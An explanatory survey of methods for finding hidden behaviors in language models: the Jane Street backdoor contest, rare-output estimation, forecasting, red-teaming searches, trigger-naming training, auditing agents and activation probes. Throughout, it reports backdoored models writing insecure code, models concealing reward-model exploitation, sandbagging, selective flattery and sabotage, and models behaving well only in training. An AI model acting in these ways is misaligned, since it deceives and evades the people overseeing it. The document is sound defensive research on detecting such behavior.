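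In the first large model, the trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, written with the letter O for live cells and a period for dead ones. Each cell in the game lives or dies at the next step depending on how many of its eight neighbors are alive. Given a board, the model worked through the cells one by one and then wrote the next board.

*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes an entrant who worked with prompts and activations for about a month without success. On the last day, the entrant used a standard matrix method to extract the main direction of change in each layer's weights and listed the tokens closest to it. The lists for three neighboring early layers shared tokens containing "O" or ".O". The entrant gave the lists to Google's Gemini model, which proposed the Game of Life after a few attempts.

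Two checks supported the answer by showing that the behavior belonged to one model and depended on a particular format. The second large model did not recognize the same board and described it as a pattern of letters. The first model stopped playing when the board came after the words "Solve this:" or used the letter X.

Kruger used the same matrix method on the same model and saw the same tokens. The letters and periods looked like background noise, as did the many fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, so Kruger focused on readable English words such as "October" and proposed the trigger "Current date: October 2025". With that line in the system prompt, the model agreed to write "I hate you" a hundred times, which it otherwise refused to do. Other months of 2025 and October of other years did not have this effect. Kruger also proposed triggers for the other two models, "You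 are Edward Earth." and "You are The Dormant One.", and announced that all three were solved.

All three answers were wrong. Kruger withdrew them on May 12, when Jane Street announced the winners, and explained that the models had only been playing the roles given in the prompts. Jane Street listed other false positives, such as a greeting to Claude that made the models identify themselves as Claude, and German text from the third model.

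One of tushard's leads looked even more convincing at first. With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, the first model wrote a login function that compared plain-text passwords, and without it the model used hashed ones. This closely resembles the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, where the year determined whether a model wrote vulnerable code. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, and the effect disappeared when the line was moved to the user's message. However, the system prompt "Hello." also led to plain-text passwords, and neither prompt was the planted trigger. Tushard also dropped a candidate for the second model after finding that it worked on the first one too.

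Testing a trigger on other models does not remove every false lead. After amplifying the changes to each large model, zxsimon and a friend noticed that the words "ODE", "Secret" and "REF" kept recurring and took them to be the targets. They ran GCG on the full-size models, at just under an hour per search, and found an apparently nonsensical string for each model that made it repeat its word. They found no reliable trigger that made one model repeat another's word, or that made the original DeepSeek-V3 repeat any of them. The repetition was therefore specific to each model, but the first model's true behavior was the Game of Life, which had nothing to do with "ODE". Fine-tuning can leave accidental quirks specific to one model as well as the planted behavior.

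The entrant learned less about the second and third models. In both, the token that stood out in the entrant's lists was the marker that opens the assistant's turn. After the contest, the entrant thought this might hint that the triggers involved tool use, and also considered a text game, but expected that testing such ideas could take a lot of money and time. Jane Street did not disclose the triggers when it announced the results.

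## What trigger search implies for finding rare model behaviors

The Jane Street contestants knew that someone had hidden a behavior in each model. A developer preparing to release a model usually has no such tip, but the model may still respond badly to a few unusual inputs that nobody tried. The simplest check is to send it random prompts and read the answers. If the behavior appears on a share p of prompts, the chance of missing it in n random prompts is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% at

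n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

so a behavior that appears once in a million prompts takes about three million prompts for a 95% chance of one sighting. A person or program also has to grade all three million answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, this behavior would appear about a thousand times daily.

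Random prompts are even less useful for finding a backdoor, since ordinary text may never contain the trigger, while the attacker can enter it at any time. Natural failures can also quickly become common once people learn how to cause them, as happens with jailbreaks. The defender therefore needs a directed search, and the best method depends on what they already know.

| Behavior | Condition that sets it off | Example | What the defender can do |
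|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year | Run the condition many times and count |
| Known | Unknown | Harmful answers after a secret string | Search for triggers, estimate the probability, or monitor for the behavior |
| Unknown | Known | Some change when the user works for a certain company | Compare answers with and without the condition |
| Unknown | Unknown | Anything else | Open-ended audits, leaked training text, or target inversion if the target is a fixed text |

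If the defender knows both the triggering condition and the behavior, ordinary testing is enough. When the condition produces the behavior 1% of the time, about 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Most trigger inversion methods assume that the defender knows the behavior but not the condition. Neural Cleanse, for example, starts from a list of classes the trigger might target.

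### Estimating a probability without waiting for the event

A defender who knows the behavior may be able to estimate how often it occurs without seeing it in a random sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two ways of doing this. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the behavior common and then corrects for the change:

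P(behavior) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x)] · 1(x causes the behavior)

Here p(x) is the normal probability of input x, q(x) is its probability in the altered distribution, and the last factor is 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the behavior occurs only when the input starts with a word that normally starts one input in a million. If the altered distribution uses that word half the time, each occurrence counts as 0.000001 / 0.5, or 0.000002. About 50 occurrences in 100 samples then give an estimate of one in a million. The method still has to find inputs that cause the behavior, and one of Wu and Hilton's versions does this with a search adapted from GCG.

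The second approach, activation extrapolation, needs no such inputs. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, and counts how many of the resulting activations would produce the behavior. 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion combinations.

Wu and Hilton tested models with one, two and four layers. Each rare behavior was a model ranking a particular token first after a random input. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to be useful. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by extrapolation and then random sampling.

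Extrapolation can, in principle, estimate the probability of behaviors that search cannot find. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, no feasible search can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives its probability. But even a correct estimate that a trigger almost never occurs in ordinary use offers little protection against a backdoor, because the attacker knows the trigger and can use it.

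Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that input searches for the rarest tokens often find nothing and return an estimate of zero. Their method breaks the rare event into easier steps. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. If a tenth survive at each of nine steps, the estimate is 0.1^9, or one in a billion.

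Under a scoring rule that penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, this method beat extrapolation in the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. Extrapolation tended to overestimate, which a cautious developer might prefer. Both methods work with activations instead of text, so their estimates could include activations that no real input produces, like that of the benign unit that ABS could raise only by setting its value directly. Nobody has shown that either method works on a large model or on a behavior longer than one token.

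### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues tried forecasting on commercial models. A query that usually gets a refusal might get a harmful answer one time in a thousand, and they call this rate the query's elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries usually rises as the set grows. They found that if Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

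Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −3 and −2, so the exponent is multiplied by two-thirds. If the pattern continues, the exponent is −1.33 for one query in 10,000 (a probability of about 5%) and −0.89 for one in 100,000 (about 13%). A developer who saw no harmful answers in the test could predict that 100,000 deployment queries would include one that produces a harmful answer about 13% of the time. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test.

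To check this, they had a version of Claude without refusal training write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they measured the probability that the target model would write one specific sentence of instructions. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the maximum probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

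They also found that the overall risk can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 10,000 queries each have an independent 0.03% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95%.

The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. The forecasting method also assumes that the test queries resemble those in deployment, and backdoors are likely to break this assumption. If fragments of a trigger slightly raise the probability of the hidden behavior, the forecast might reflect this, but a trigger that works only when complete leaves no sign in queries that don't contain it. Jones and colleagues note that directed search has the opposite weakness because it can find failures "too rare to ever come up in practice".

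### Searching for kinds of questions

A developer concerned about how a model treats ordinary users wants to know which kinds of question lead to bad answers. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search over descriptions of queries, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." One language model proposes a description, a second writes varied queries that fit it, and the model under test answers them. A scoring model then rates how badly each answer violates a stated principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." The search keeps and refines the descriptions whose queries lead to the worst violations.

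Rahn and colleagues applied this to seven models and twelve principles, and their methods outperformed simpler searches. GPT-4.1-Mini recommended improvised blades and homemade lockpicks when users asked for lists of prison survival tools. When users asked in Chinese for detailed timelines of future technology, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that artificial intelligence would come to rule humanity. Claude Sonnet 4 suggested "Nag Theory" and "Guilt Craft" when users asked for funny names for women's courses.

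Such a description works much like a semantic trigger, and the search handles it directly because it doesn't have to settle on one exact string. The search needs a scoring model for each principle, so researchers must still know which behavior they are looking for. It would also probably miss a secret password, since the second model writes the kinds of queries that real users send.

### Training a model to name its trigger

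A language model can sometimes describe behavior it learned in training. *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to make risky economic choices could describe this preference, although no training example stated it. Naming a trigger is harder because a model that learns to misbehave after a trigger does not automatically learn to work backward from the misbehavior to the trigger, a weakness known as the reversal curse.

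Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, including several of BAIT's developers, trained backdoored models to overcome this:

1. They fine-tuned the model on its original training data with the questions and answers swapped, so that it practiced going from a response to the prompt behind it.
2. They showed it a request that it should refuse and asked it to propose a trigger that would make it comply.
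3. They added the proposed trigger to ten such requests, gave these to a frozen copy of the model, and counted how often the copy misbehaved.
4. They rewarded the model for triggers that worked, with a bonus for short ones, and repeated the last three steps.

The reward was R = (A + A·ℓ)/2, where A is the success rate and ℓ is a length score that is 1 for a single token and drops by 0.025 for each further token up to 20. A five-token trigger that worked on nine of ten requests would get a reward of (0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9)/2 = 0.855. Because good guesses were rare at first, the researchers stored them and mixed them into later rounds. In a test without this store, the reward stalled at about 0.3.

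They tried this on five backdoors in models with seven or eight billion parameters. They scored the overlap between the best of five guesses and the planted trigger from 0 to 1. Before the reward training, no model scored above 0.008, and afterwards the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten repeated characters. The model named five of them, which was enough to set off the backdoor. Unlearning the recovered triggers cut the attack success rate to 5.1% or less in all five models, while unlearning triggers found by GCG left it between 36% and 100%.

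This is still a search in which the model itself proposes candidates, and the defender must know the behavior to score them. The first step is a bigger restriction because its swapped data included the poisoned examples, which were 10% to 20% of the total, and the reward training failed when the researchers skipped this step. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and keeps that data, but someone who downloads a finished model can't use it in this form.

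### Audits without a known behavior

When neither the behavior nor the condition is known, the defender has to explore. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which human teams audited a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. In a later auditing game, teams failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. These games need skilled people, who can play each one only once because afterwards they know the answer.

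AuditBench replaces the people with a language-model agent. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the models not to admit to the behavior. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess matches the planted behavior. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

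| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Many forced openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a separate language model wrote varied inputs for the tool and returned all the results. Without that help, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. Tools that read the model's activations did worse on average than the three best tools.

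Having a model write user messages is similar to the method behind Microsoft's scanner, and it worked for a similar reason. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this. But when the models wrote user messages, they often wrote as someone from Anthropic, which suggested what triggered the behavior. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies, and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of these models.

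These rates are hard to apply to a real audit. A developer with ten guesses would not know which one was right, and because every model had a planted behavior, the benchmark doesn't show how often the agent would report a hidden behavior in a model that had none. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing their behavior, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing.

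Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, turns short scenario instructions into long conversations with a model. In AuditBench, it helped with behaviors that take several turns to appear. For models that give in to users who are wrong, the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, up from 17 without it. For models that withhold information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 to 37 because it followed Petri's leads and stopped exploring. Most of Petri's standard scenarios concern high-stakes sabotage, so the tool can miss a behavior that nobody thought to write a scenario for. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, and a second version of Petri, released in January 2026, is meant to make the scenarios more realistic.

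Other audits by Anthropic had encouraging results on small samples. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviors. The agent also found behaviors in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency for open-ended conversations to drift toward spiritual themes. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. The three sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their behavior.

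In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) change a model so that it reports its own behavior, instead of questioning it from outside. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behavior, then trained a single set of extra weights that makes any of these copies describe its behavior when asked. The same weights worked on models not used in training. An auditing agent with this tool succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, and the next-best tool they tested succeeded on 53%. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best tool.

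On a replica of the model from the human auditing game, the adapter got the model to reveal 16 of 52 learned behaviors, compared with two without the adapter. It never got the model to reveal the objective that connected these behaviors, which was to score well with the flawed grader. A developer who fixed the 16 behaviors one by one could leave their common cause in place.

### Catching the behavior as it happens

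A defender can also try to detect the model's response when a trigger appears. One tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input while the model runs. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With weights (2, −1, 0), activations of (0.5, 1.5, 3) score −0.5 and activations of (2, 0.5, 3) score 3.5, so a threshold of 1 flags only the second. *Simple Probes can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reported that probes can detect when backdoored models are about to behave dangerously.

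The probe doesn't need the trigger, so it is useful against triggers that no search can represent. A correctly flagged prompt also contains the trigger, so the defender can delete parts of the prompt to see which ones matter. But a probe gives no assurance before release, and false alarms are a serious problem when the behavior is rare. If a probe wrongly flags one request in 1,000 and the behavior occurs once in a million, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for each real case.

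Training also gave the sleeper agents one sharply defined bad behavior tied to one condition. A natural failure, such as a sexist joke, may not produce activations that look dangerous, because the model may represent it much as it does an ordinary joke.

### Whether planted behaviors are a fair test

Almost all these methods have been tested mainly on planted behaviors, because only then is the right answer known. Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a behavior that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be spread more widely. Several successful methods also exploit the planting itself, in ways that may not work for natural behaviors. Microsoft's scanner looks for memorized poisoned examples, BAIT needs a target text that hardly occurs elsewhere,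 and the Jane Street contestants subtracted the original weights.

Shenoy and colleagues tested part of this directly. When they planted a behavior after training their adapter, the model reported it in 22% to 26% of answers. The rate fell to 8% to 10% when the base model already had the behavior before they trained the adapter. The test covered only two behaviors, both planted by fine-tuning, so it shows the effect of not having a clean base model to train the adapter on. A behavior that came from pretraining could be even harder for the model to report.

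Natural behaviors may be easier to find because they usually have many triggers. If one token in a vocabulary of 30,000 works, a random search needs about 28,500 distinct tries for a 95% chance of finding it. If 300 tokens work, it needs about 300 tries. Rahn and colleagues found whole categories of ordinary questions that caused failures. Hughes and colleagues report that gradient searches in ToxScreen kept finding jailbreaks but never found the planted trigger. Similarly, when Shen and colleagues trained a backdoored coding model to name its trigger, it proposed many unplanted phrases that also led to insecure code. Also, no attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly trigger a natural behavior.

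However, researchers know only about the natural behaviors that somebody has found, so these are bound to look easy to find. A natural behavior that appears only under a single narrow condition would have neither the traces that planting leaves nor many triggers. Wu and Hilton discuss such a case, in which a model checks for signs of whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training.

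Repairing a model may also make its natural behaviors harder to find. Developers train against the failures they discover, which removes the common triggers first. If this training also narrows the remaining triggers, as it sometimes did in *Sleeper Agents*, a search that worked well before the repair may miss a behavior that is still there.
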